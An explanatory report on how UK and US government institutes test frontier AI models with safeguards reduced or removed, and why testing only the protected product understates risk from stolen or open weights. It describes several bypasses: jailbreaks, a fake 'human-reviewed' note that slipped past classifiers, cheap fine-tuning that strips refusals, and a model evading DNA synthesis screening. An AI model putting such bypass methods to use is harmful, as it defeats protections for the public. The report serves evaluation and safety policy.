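# Government testers' access to AI models without safeguards before release

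## What is a safeguard-free model, and which government bodies test AI before release?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart test some of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, before the public can use them. The American body is part of the Commerce Department and has had three names, but in documents about testing it is most often called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies work under voluntary agreements with AI developers, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

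An AI model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. The models people use in ChatGPT or Claude have safeguards, meaning everything that keeps a model from giving harmful help. A safeguard-free version is a model with its main safeguards removed. Commercial systems have several safeguards, so developers can remove different combinations of them, and the value of a test depends on which ones they removed.

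### The path of a harmful request

A user who asks a chatbot for step-by-step help growing a dangerous virus will typically meet most of the obstacles below, though the details vary by product.

When a user's prompt reaches the developer's servers, an input classifier screens it. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and can block them. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic describes its Constitutional Classifiers as a system for spotting and preventing jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's protections.

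If the classifier lets the request through, the servers add it to a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer writes and the user does not normally see. These may include an instruction to avoid certain subjects. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside testers who can read the system prompt are more likely to know whether a model failed to answer because it lacked the ability or because the prompt constrained it.

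The request then reaches the model, which will probably decline it because of refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to turn down requests of this kind. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier checks the text before the user sees it and can cut it off.

Monitoring covers a user's activity over a longer period. Automated systems flag suspicious exchanges, and a user who keeps trying new wordings collects more flags, which can lead to an account ban. OpenAI says in a statement on community safety that a ban may mean disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts, and trying to detect and stop new ones.

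Each safeguard sometimes fails, so developers stack several to limit the damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this practice "defence-in-depth". Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It also compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. The best safeguards therefore make misuse much slower and easier to notice, though not impossible.

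Of these layers, only refusal training is in the weights. The developer applies the system prompt, classifiers, monitoring and bans on its own servers. If someone obtains the weights and runs them on other machines, only the refusal training remains, and further training can remove it.

The division also matters for products that have not been stolen, because a developer can adjust the server layers after release without retraining the model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on that model by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too much harmless work, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. A safeguard test done before that change covered a different form of the product from the one customers now use.

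### What "without safeguards" can mean

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement agency that houses the US government's AI testing body. Its May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, states that developers frequently give government testers models with "reduced or removed safeguards". The phrase could refer to at least five different arrangements.

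Of these, a helpful-only model removes safeguards from the weights most thoroughly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines it as a model that answers any request, even a harmful one, and says developers produce this behaviour through post-training, the stage after the main training run. Charnock and colleagues define it as a version without harmlessness training, which means the developer leaves out the training to refuse rather than training the model to comply. Either way, its weights differ from the product's, so the two may differ somewhat in ability. Testing it can show what knowledge and skill the model offers when it does not refuse, but not how often a customer would get such help from the product.

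Developers can also hand over the release model with its classifiers off. The weights are the ones customers will use, and the model still has its refusal training. Testers can see how well the refusals hold up alone, then repeat the same attacks with the classifiers on to measure how much protection they add. This is an unreliable way to measure ability, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Access to the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, helps testers distinguish refusal from inability, according to Charnock and colleagues.

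An early checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from some point in its training. OpenAI has given outside organisations early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. Testing them weeks before release can produce findings in time to change the release. But a checkpoint may come from before refusal training or include nearly all of it, so the term alone doesn't specify which safeguards were present. The model may also change after testing begins. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who start 20 business days before release may be working on a version too different from the one the developer deploys. Test results from a checkpoint describe only that copy, and applying them to the finished model requires a separate justification.

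Suspending account bans lets testers make hundreds of attempts that would normally get them removed from the platform, while leaving the model and filters unchanged. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the company did this for UK AISI in 2025, while the British team looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests. Testing without bans can establish that a jailbreak exists, but not that a real attacker would avoid a ban long enough to find it. OpenAI says that by the end of that work, developing a universal jailbreak against the full moderation system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags, so an ordinary user trying the same thing would probably have been banned. This counts in the product's favour, but how much depends on how well the company recognises banned people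 who return under another name.

A trusted-access version, a product with relaxed safeguards that a developer sells or lends to vetted customers, is the arrangement most easily mistaken for a helpful-only model. One example is Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards" as Fable 5.1. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted individuals and organisations. Mythos 5.1 still has safeguards in those two fields, but they are "more permissive", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the models' tests and safeguards. At first only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*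 (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld it from UK AISI before release.

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share one model, so any ability that testers find in Mythos 5.1, such as breaking into a practice network, is also present in Fable 5.1 behind stricter blocks. In its risk assessment for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A failure on Mythos 5.1 is harder to interpret, because one of the remaining safeguards may have caused it. Tests on Mythos 5.1 also cannot show how well the stricter blocks on Fable 5.1 work.

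These arrangements can overlap. For instance, a developer could put a helpful-only model behind working classifiers to see what they catch when the model never refuses. So readers who are told only that testers had a model "without safeguards" can't tell which safeguards were missing.

None of this requires a developer to hand over the weights. Charnock and colleagues sort access by depth. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the model's internal workings or lets them fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). With white-box access, they can see the internals fully. The paper classes helpful-only models and switched-off classifiers as black-box access, so government testers can receive a model that has no protections but still be unable to see how it works inside.

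### Two kinds of test

Government testers run two kinds of evaluation. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. A safeguard evaluation measures how well its protections hold against someone trying to get past them. A model can do badly on one and well on the other. For example, a very capable model may have strong protections, and a model with weak protections may have no information useful to a criminal.

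A capability evaluation needs a version of the model without safeguards because refusals hide what the model can do. Suppose an exam has 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. The protected model refuses 60 of them, answers 40 and gets 30 right. It scores 30 per cent if refusals count as failures and 75 per cent if the tester leaves them out. Neither figure measures its ability, because the 60 refused questions are probably the most dangerous ones, and nobody knows how the model would have done on them. A helpful-only model attempts all 100. When a test misses a dangerous ability, Charnock and colleagues call the error a false negative. They also note that a developer who publishes only results with safeguards applied makes a system look less dangerous than it might prove once someone finds a jailbreak. Results from before the developer applies safeguards are usually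 called pre-mitigation, and those from after are called post-mitigation.

In its work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, for example, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They were judging the quality of the model's guidance, and refusals would have interfered with that. OpenAI distinguishes this exercise from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and stress-test particular safeguards.

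Removing a model's refusals is not enough to reveal everything it can do. Testers also need good prompts, suitable tools and time to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. Charnock and colleagues observe that results from questioning alone vary with the tester's technique, and that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on ability. Testers often have little time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low score from a helpful-only model after a few days' testing is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

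Testers also need an unprotected version to evaluate the safeguards themselves, partly because it lets them build attacks in stages. Anthropic gave the British and American teams versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger safeguards. A team that starts with the fully protected system learns only that an attack failed, not where it failed. For similar reasons, OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so that UK AISI could examine parts of its system separately.

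The other reason to use a helpful-only model is to score jailbreaks. A jailbreak may get past every filter and still produce a muddled or useless answer, so testers compare that answer with the helpful-only model's answer to the same question to judge whether they have extracted anything dangerous. Anthropic briefly mentions that helpful-only versions allowed precise scoring of harmful outputs as well as capability measurements.

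Evaluating safeguards still requires testing the protected product, because some weaknesses exist only there. Government testers found that material could get past Anthropic's early classifiers entirely if a false note claimed that a human had already reviewed it. In OpenAI's product, UK AISI found configuration faults that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Neither problem would have appeared in a model without safeguards, which has no classifiers or moderation.

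### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, according to CEPA, a Washington policy institute, and it recruited staff from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. It began as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Critics thought the change narrowed its remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government appeared no longer to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. The change mattered less for testing dangerous abilities, since misuse in fields such as biology and hacking is a security matter under either name. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*,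 its security specialists aim to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers strengthen their systems.

In July 2026 the government broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute kept its name, which the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) still used that September. After the move, the AI Security Institute's own website still described it as a directorate of the science department.

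### The American centre and the TRAINS Taskforce

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US Department of Commerce, *AI Safety Institute*). The centre stayed within NIST and became industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems, according to NIST (2025). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

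In 2026 the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name does not limit the centre to a future class of AI. On its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST also gives it duties that are not among the British institute's stated purposes, such as assessing adversaries' AI systems and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Most documents on pre-release testing predate this change and use the name CAISI.

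The centre is small for such a list. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had also recently become involved, and that centre officials had been asked to report informally to one of its offices.

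Other parts of the US government make up for some of the shortage of staff and specialist knowledge. The centre convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of experts from several federal agencies. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may join the centre's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The centre leads unclassified evaluations, but its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in May 2026, also support testing in classified settings.

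## Why does testing only the protected version understate the risk from stolen or released weights?

A test of the protected product measures the model and its safeguards together. Someone who steals the weights or downloads published ones gets only the model. The argument for testing an unprotected version depends on three claims: refusals hide an ability without removing it, anyone who holds the weights avoids every safeguard on the developer's servers, and further training removes the model's own refusals at low cost. If all three hold, a low score for the protected product doesn't establish an upper limit on what a thief or downloader could do.

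### Refusals and abilities

Refusal training usually leaves in place what the model learned earlier from textbooks, scientific papers and computer code. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested this on Llama 3, Meta's family of models that anyone can download. They measured knowledge separately from willingness, using multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves but cover topics useful to a weapon-maker. They took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so a refusal could not lower the score. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the knowledge scores but raised the share of dangerous requests that the models answered from under 5 per cent in most cases to as much as 95 per cent.

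This is good evidence that a model keeps its knowledge after refusal training. It is weaker evidence that the model can give practical help, because a model can pick the right answer from four options and still be unable to guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work.

### What stays on the developer's servers

Classifiers, monitoring and account bans are applied on the developer's servers, so they don't cover copies of the weights running elsewhere. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers permanently give up these measures when they release an open-weight model, which means publishing its weights for download. They can't watch for misuse, tighten a filter after finding a gap in it, or withdraw the model.

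Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, that the risk remaining after release depends largely on whether a model's safety training survives further training by others. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

If a company keeps unprotected weights for research, a thief who copies them has no refusals to remove. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that the danger from a break-in is greatest at such companies.

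### The cost of removing refusals

The reported cost of removing a model's safety training has stayed in the hundreds of dollars while models have become far more capable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites earlier work that removed it from Meta's 2023 model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. In April 2026 a group from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions evaluated Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes it as the strongest open-weight language model at the time and puts the computing cost of retraining it at less than $500. According to another summary of the evaluation, *Automated draft from LLL*, one person cut the model's refusals from 100 per cent to 5 per cent in about ten hours of work, and the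 model kept its core abilities.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. An automated grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the altered model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. On every model, at least one attack that met this condition produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

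All 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). In preliminary runs on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the highest scores were 0.88 and 0.93, so size alone gave no protection in that range. The leading open models of 2026 are much larger still.

Removing safeguards can damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 90 per cent condition and maximised only harmfulness, one model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model this damaged will comply with any request but can give little useful help. Dombrowski and colleagues found that one method of removing Llama 3's safeguards typically made its answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the loss was smaller in larger models and a different technique caused almost none. More skilled attackers will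 therefore probably avoid the damage that careless ones may cause.

Adam Hadley, who directs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reported in CTC Sentinel (2026) on a test that asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity. Two were versions that outsiders had stripped of safety training and posted on mainstream download sites. They complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Hadley also reports that someone has removed refusals from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, but warns that removing them gets harder as models grow and that the results at the largest scale are uncertain. As of July 2026, it was not publicly known whether the newest and largest open models would resist this removal.

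Most people will never try to remove a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. But if just one such group removes the safeguards and publishes the result, anyone else with enough hardware can download and run it.

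### Can training make refusals harder to remove?

If developers could make refusals permanent, the third premise would be false. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, but most have done badly when other people attacked them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors of defences often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step is one update to the weights. When outside teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best resisted several hundred steps.

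Their own results are similar. They applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. An earlier model, defended with a method called TAR, did lower the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before anyone attacked it, it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended original.

Defences did better against a deliberately limited attack. After the researchers tuned one defence, Booster, the attack's harmfulness score on one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. On another model, Booster lowered the score only to 0.41. This kind of training may prevent casual or accidental damage to a model's refusals, but an attacker who has stolen a valuable model has strong reason to use the full-strength attack.

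The better counter-evidence comes from keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed about 8 to 9 per cent of documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

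Filtering challenges the first premise as well as the third. If a model never learned virology, it has no virology knowledge for a refusal to conceal, so testing the protected version could come close to measuring the true risk. The evidence is limited, though, because the models had 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers did not train them to compete with the best of that size and measured their knowledge through proxy questions. A filtered model could also still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool, and no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined this with retraining. Filtering may also work better for specialist virology than for hacking, because the code that teaches a model to break into computers is hard to separate from the code that makes it a good programmer.

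For now, the third premise holds for ordinary refusal training on every model in the published tests. It is less certain for the largest models, which outsiders have tested little, and for models whose developers have filtered the training data.

### Two worked examples

The figures in both examples are illustrative.

The first concerns what a test measures. Let *c* be the share of tasks that a model can do and *r* the share that it refuses. If the tester counts each refusal as a failure, then:

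measured score = *c*(1 − *r*)

Suppose a developer has decided that a score of 0.6 or more is dangerous. A model that can do 70 per cent of the tasks in a test but refuses 80 per cent of them scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, far below that threshold. Without safeguards, the same model scores 0.7 and exceeds it.

The formula assumes that the model is as likely to refuse a task it can do as one it can't. Real refusals probably break this assumption, because developers aim them at the most dangerous requests, which may be harder or easier than the rest. In this example, the protected score stays well below the threshold even without the assumption. The model attempts only 20 of the 100 tasks, so its score is between 0, if it fails them all, and 0.2, if it completes them all.

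Independence matters much more when a tester has only the protected result and wants to estimate the model's true ability from it. If independence holds, the tester can divide 0.14 by 0.2 to get the true figure of 0.7. Otherwise, the tester knows only that the model did 14 tasks in 100 and might have managed any number of the 80 it refused, so its true ability could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.94. The threshold of 0.6 falls inside that range, so the tester cannot tell from the protected test whether the model is dangerous.

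Dombrowski and colleagues similarly multiply a model's accuracy on harmless questions by its rate of compliance with dangerous ones. They acknowledge that this may overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

The second example concerns expected harm, which weights each outcome by its probability. Let *q* be the chance that someone outside the company obtains the weights, H(protected) the harm if nobody does, and H(unprotected) the harm if somebody does:

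expected harm = (1 − *q*)H(protected) + *q*H(unprotected)

If a model would cause 1 unit of harm with its safeguards in place and 100 units if its weights were stolen or released, and the chance of theft or release is 2 per cent, the expected harm is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98 units. About two thirds of that comes from the possibility of theft or release. An assessor who looked only at the protected version would estimate the harm at 1 unit, about a third of the expected total, while one who looked only at the unprotected model would estimate it at 100 units, more than thirty times the expected total.

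With those harms, escape accounts for more than half of the total once *q* passes about 1 per cent. If better security cut *q* to 0.2 per cent, the total would drop to about 1.2 and escape would account for a sixth of it. The formula is crude because it uses one number for all the harm that could follow a theft. An intelligence service that stole a model and kept it secret would do different harm from a thief who posted it online.

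### The case for reporting both results

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argue that companies should test models both with and without safeguards, and report both results. On their account, a pre-mitigation test estimates the worst an attacker could do with unrestricted access, and a post-mitigation test shows whether the safeguards work. The post-mitigation result gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do through the product, because nobody can try every jailbreak. The pre-mitigation result is also approximate, since testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do.

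They add that release decisions depend on the combination. The table shows their four cases, with the models from their case study placed according to the thresholds they used.

| Dangerous ability without safeguards? | Does the product refuse reliably? | What follows | Models in the case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Probably safe to sell, and possibly to release as open weights | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
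| No | No | Possibly safe now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives | None |
| Yes | Yes | Possibly safe to offer through the company's servers, with the weights under guard | o1 |
| Yes | No | Stronger safeguards before any release | GPT-4o |

The researchers in the case study had no access to pre-mitigation versions of these four models, so they used a stand-in, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions called WMDP-Chem. Its designers chose questions that test knowledge relevant to weapons but are harmless enough that protected models almost never refuse them. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75 per cent correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 per cent and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 per cent.

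To measure the safeguards, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests of the kind a would-be poisoner might send, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with half of these, and the other three models complied with 10 to 15 per cent. o1 refused most of the dangerous requests, but a test of knowledge alone would have rated it about the same as GPT-4o.

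The placings depend on the researchers' thresholds of 60 per cent for accuracy and 20 per cent for compliance, which their online summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, calls "arbitrary". The paper shows that with an accuracy threshold of 80 per cent, none of the four models would count as dangerous. A threshold of 50 per cent would move Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the same row as o1. The exercise demonstrates a way of reasoning about two results, not a safety rating of those models, which are old by now.

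If harmless stand-in questions put to the protected product can reveal what a model knows, a tester might not need the unprotected version. But Bowen and colleagues describe their method as a close enough substitute to illustrate the argument, and say that an ideal test would use the unprotected version. The method gives a lower bound on what the model knows, and it would be hard to extend to long practical tasks such as breaking into a network, where a harmless version may leave out exactly the steps that matter.

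In an appendix, the researchers retrained five Llama 3 models, whose weights they did have, to approximate helpful-only versions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions changed by at most 2 percentage points, while refusals of the open-ended dangerous requests fell from 46–84 per cent to 3–21 per cent. Both results fit the argument, but a third fits less well. The share of open-ended requests answered correctly rose in only one model, stayed the same in another and fell in three, whereas it should have risen in all five if removing refusals simply uncovered a fixed ability. The researchers distrust this measure, partly because some models scored higher than their refusal rates should have allowed, and with only 39 questions a few answers change the result. The appendix therefore shows that retraining can sharply reduce refusals while preserving knowledge, but not that the retrained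 models gave more dangerous help.

Bowen and colleagues consider the objection that a developer needs only one convincing reason to think a model safe, either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it reliably refuses to use them. They reply that a second test still helps with planning. Refusal rates on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one, and an unprotected test shows how much harm a model could do if good safeguards failed. They also address the objection that any capability test can miss something, saying that policymakers should treat the results as minimums and leave a safety margin.

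Their survey of company reports in early 2025 found that few developers reported test results from both before and after mitigation. OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions without defining the term, and Google had reported only on the protected Gemini 1.5. The researchers want companies to report both kinds of result, and to send confidential details to government institutes when publishing them would be dangerous. They also want the law to require companies to give safety-focused government agencies the pre-mitigation models, under strict security, so the agencies can check the companies' claims independently.

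### How much does theft matter?

For a closed model, the weakest part of the argument is the chance of theft. Bowen and colleagues call model weights prime targets and cite a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, on securing them, but they don't estimate how likely a theft is to succeed. A well-defended company could reasonably claim that its *q* is far below the 2 per cent in the example.

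Even if *q* is small, a company needs the unprotected test result to decide how much to spend on security. If it saw only the protected score of 0.14 in the first example, it might conclude that the weights need little protection and spend too little on it. That would make theft more likely, and theft of this model would do serious harm. The case study's practical advice for o1 was to secure the weights and prevent malicious fine-tuning.

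People can also get round a closed model's safeguards without stealing its weights. They can use jailbreaks, and some developers sell customers the ability to fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a study in which researchers compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through such fine-tuning for less than $0.20, and concludes that restricting open weights misses the more basic weakness. That is a fair point about policy, but it strengthens the case for testing without safeguards, because fine-tuning is another reason the protected version's score can understate the risk. The comparison with open weights is limited, since the company can screen the training data, filter the altered model's output and close the customer's account.

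A different objection is that most people will use only the deployed product. Tse and colleagues lean towards this view for closed models, which they think developers can assess as deployed, with refusals, system prompts and monitoring in place. This is right for estimating everyday misuse. A regulator who saw only a helpful-only model's results might block a product whose safeguards work well. In the second example, this error gives 100 when the answer is 2.98. This is a reason to run both tests, since an assessment of the deployed system describes the risk only while the company keeps control of the weights.

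Government testers have at least sometimes tested models without some of the deployed product's safeguards. When Britain's AISI and America's CAISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with leading American models in July 2026, they switched off system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure "maximal capabilities", according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

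The risk from stolen weights also depends on what an attacker could get legally. UK AISI found that the best open models it tested in mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persisted, stealing a leading closed model would give an attacker a head start of several months over someone who waited for a comparable open model. That could matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where defenders use the time to fix the flaws that AI finds. The estimate covers only cyber abilities, and it may not hold after the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

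### Why released weights are the stronger case

With open weights, anyone can have the model, so there is no need to estimate the chance of theft. *q* is 1, and expected harm is H(unprotected). Many people will still use the model with its refusals intact, but those refusals no longer restrain anyone who wants to remove them.

Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced outsider could get it to do with further training. They would also set the danger threshold lower than for a closed model, because more people can alter an open model and nobody can monitor them. Even testing a helpful-only version may understate what the weights make possible, because an outsider can remove the refusals and then train the model to be better at a dangerous task.

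Release is also irreversible. The developer cannot change weights that others have already downloaded, and attackers can try safeguard-removal techniques invented later. According to the framework, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing dual-use risks (from abilities that serve both legitimate work and attacks). Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before wider access, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

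Some open models refuse so little that testing them with safeguards gives nearly the same result as testing them without. In the first formula, the measured score is almost equal to *c* when *r* is near zero. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, days before Moonshot published the weights, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). UK AISI also reported that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of two other Chinese open models. It thought its scores for those two were probably still slight underestimates, because it had not tried to tune the models for the tasks.

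Releasing a dangerous model may add little danger if equally capable ones are already freely available. Tse and colleagues call this added danger marginal risk and recommend measuring it against existing tools. The protected version's score is a poor basis for that comparison, because a model that refuses often would look weaker than rivals that refuse rarely. The developer could then conclude that releasing the model adds no danger, when it would actually give attackers the most capable model available.

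## How much do test results change when safeguards are removed?

Removing safeguards has lowered some scores by about 12 percentage points and raised others from zero to nearly full marks. The effect depends largely on the type of test. On written questions about laboratory work, versions with and without safeguards usually score about the same, and the version without them sometimes scores worse. On practical tasks with an obviously dangerous purpose, the version with safeguards may refuse to start, in which case its score doesn't measure what the model can do.

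### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without refusals

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the company released it to a limited group of organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers two versions of the same checkpoint: a launch candidate with refusal training and a "railfree" helpful-only model. OpenAI switched off its biology classifiers for the assessment, so both versions had less protection than the product customers get, and any difference between their results comes from the model rather than the filters.

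SecureBio gave the model four written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and a model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers everyday laboratory methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse, and World-Class Bio tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

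The launch candidate scored about 54 per cent on the virology test, 60 per cent on molecular biology and 68 per cent on World-Class Bio. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists SecureBio's best result from any configuration, which matches the launch candidate's score to the nearest point on all three tests. The railfree version therefore probably did no better on them. The best result on the human pathogen test was 68.4 per cent, but the system card does not attribute it to either version. SecureBio reserves the complete scores for its full technical report.

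The practical tasks gave less uniform results. In one, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. The launch candidate recovered 82 per cent of the original tools' performance on average, and OpenAI reports 85 per cent for the railfree version. One might expect such a small gap on a task that looks like ordinary research.

Another task was to design DNA sequences that would get past the software that DNA synthesis companies use to check orders for dangerous sequences. The launch candidate refused outright, so a tester who had only that version would have found no ability. The railfree version set a new record, and on the large majority of attempts it found a known way to evade one commercial screening algorithm. SecureBio adds that the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to carry out, so the record doesn't mean that the model can defeat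 screening in practice.

The same task shows that a trend in protected scores can mislead. SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, again with the classifiers off, and that model refused only 23 per cent of attempts in whole or in part. Someone following the protected versions would have seen a fairly strong performance from GPT-5.5 and nothing from its successor, and might have concluded that the newer model had lost the ability.

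The firm refusal on this task did not extend to all others. After the limited release, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards with a set of high-risk biology prompts. The model refused 66 per cent of them, compared with more than 90 per cent for the best models on that test.

### When the unprotected version scores lower

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains the fullest set of paired scores, given as average percentages. SecureBio ran each written test ten times on GPT-5's reasoning model and on a helpful-only version of it. The card includes similar pairs for the older o3.

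| Written test | GPT-5, protected | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3, protected | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4 | 37.7 | 42.0 | Not reported |
| Virology, text-only questions | 46.0 | 40.6 | 44.8 | 40.4 |
| Human pathogens | 53.7 | 42.9 | 58.3 | 46.0 |
| Molecular biology | 48.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 41.1 |
| World-Class Bio | 47.6 | 46.6 | 44.1 | 47.3 |

The helpful-only version did worse in seven of the nine pairs. The drops for helpful-only GPT-5 on virology and human pathogens are several times larger than the run-to-run variation in an average of ten runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The GPT-5 differences on molecular biology and World-Class Bio are small enough to be noise.

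The card does not explain the losses. SecureBio reported that refusals on these tests were rare or absent, so the helpful-only versions could gain almost nothing by answering more questions. The extra training could still lower their scores, as it did for Llama 3 when Dombrowski and colleagues removed its safeguards. The two GPT-5 versions are also dated 13 days apart, so some of the difference may come from other changes OpenAI made in between.

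The drops in score on these tests hardly matter for a release decision, because both versions of GPT-5 scored well above the human experts' averages on virology, human pathogens and molecular biology.

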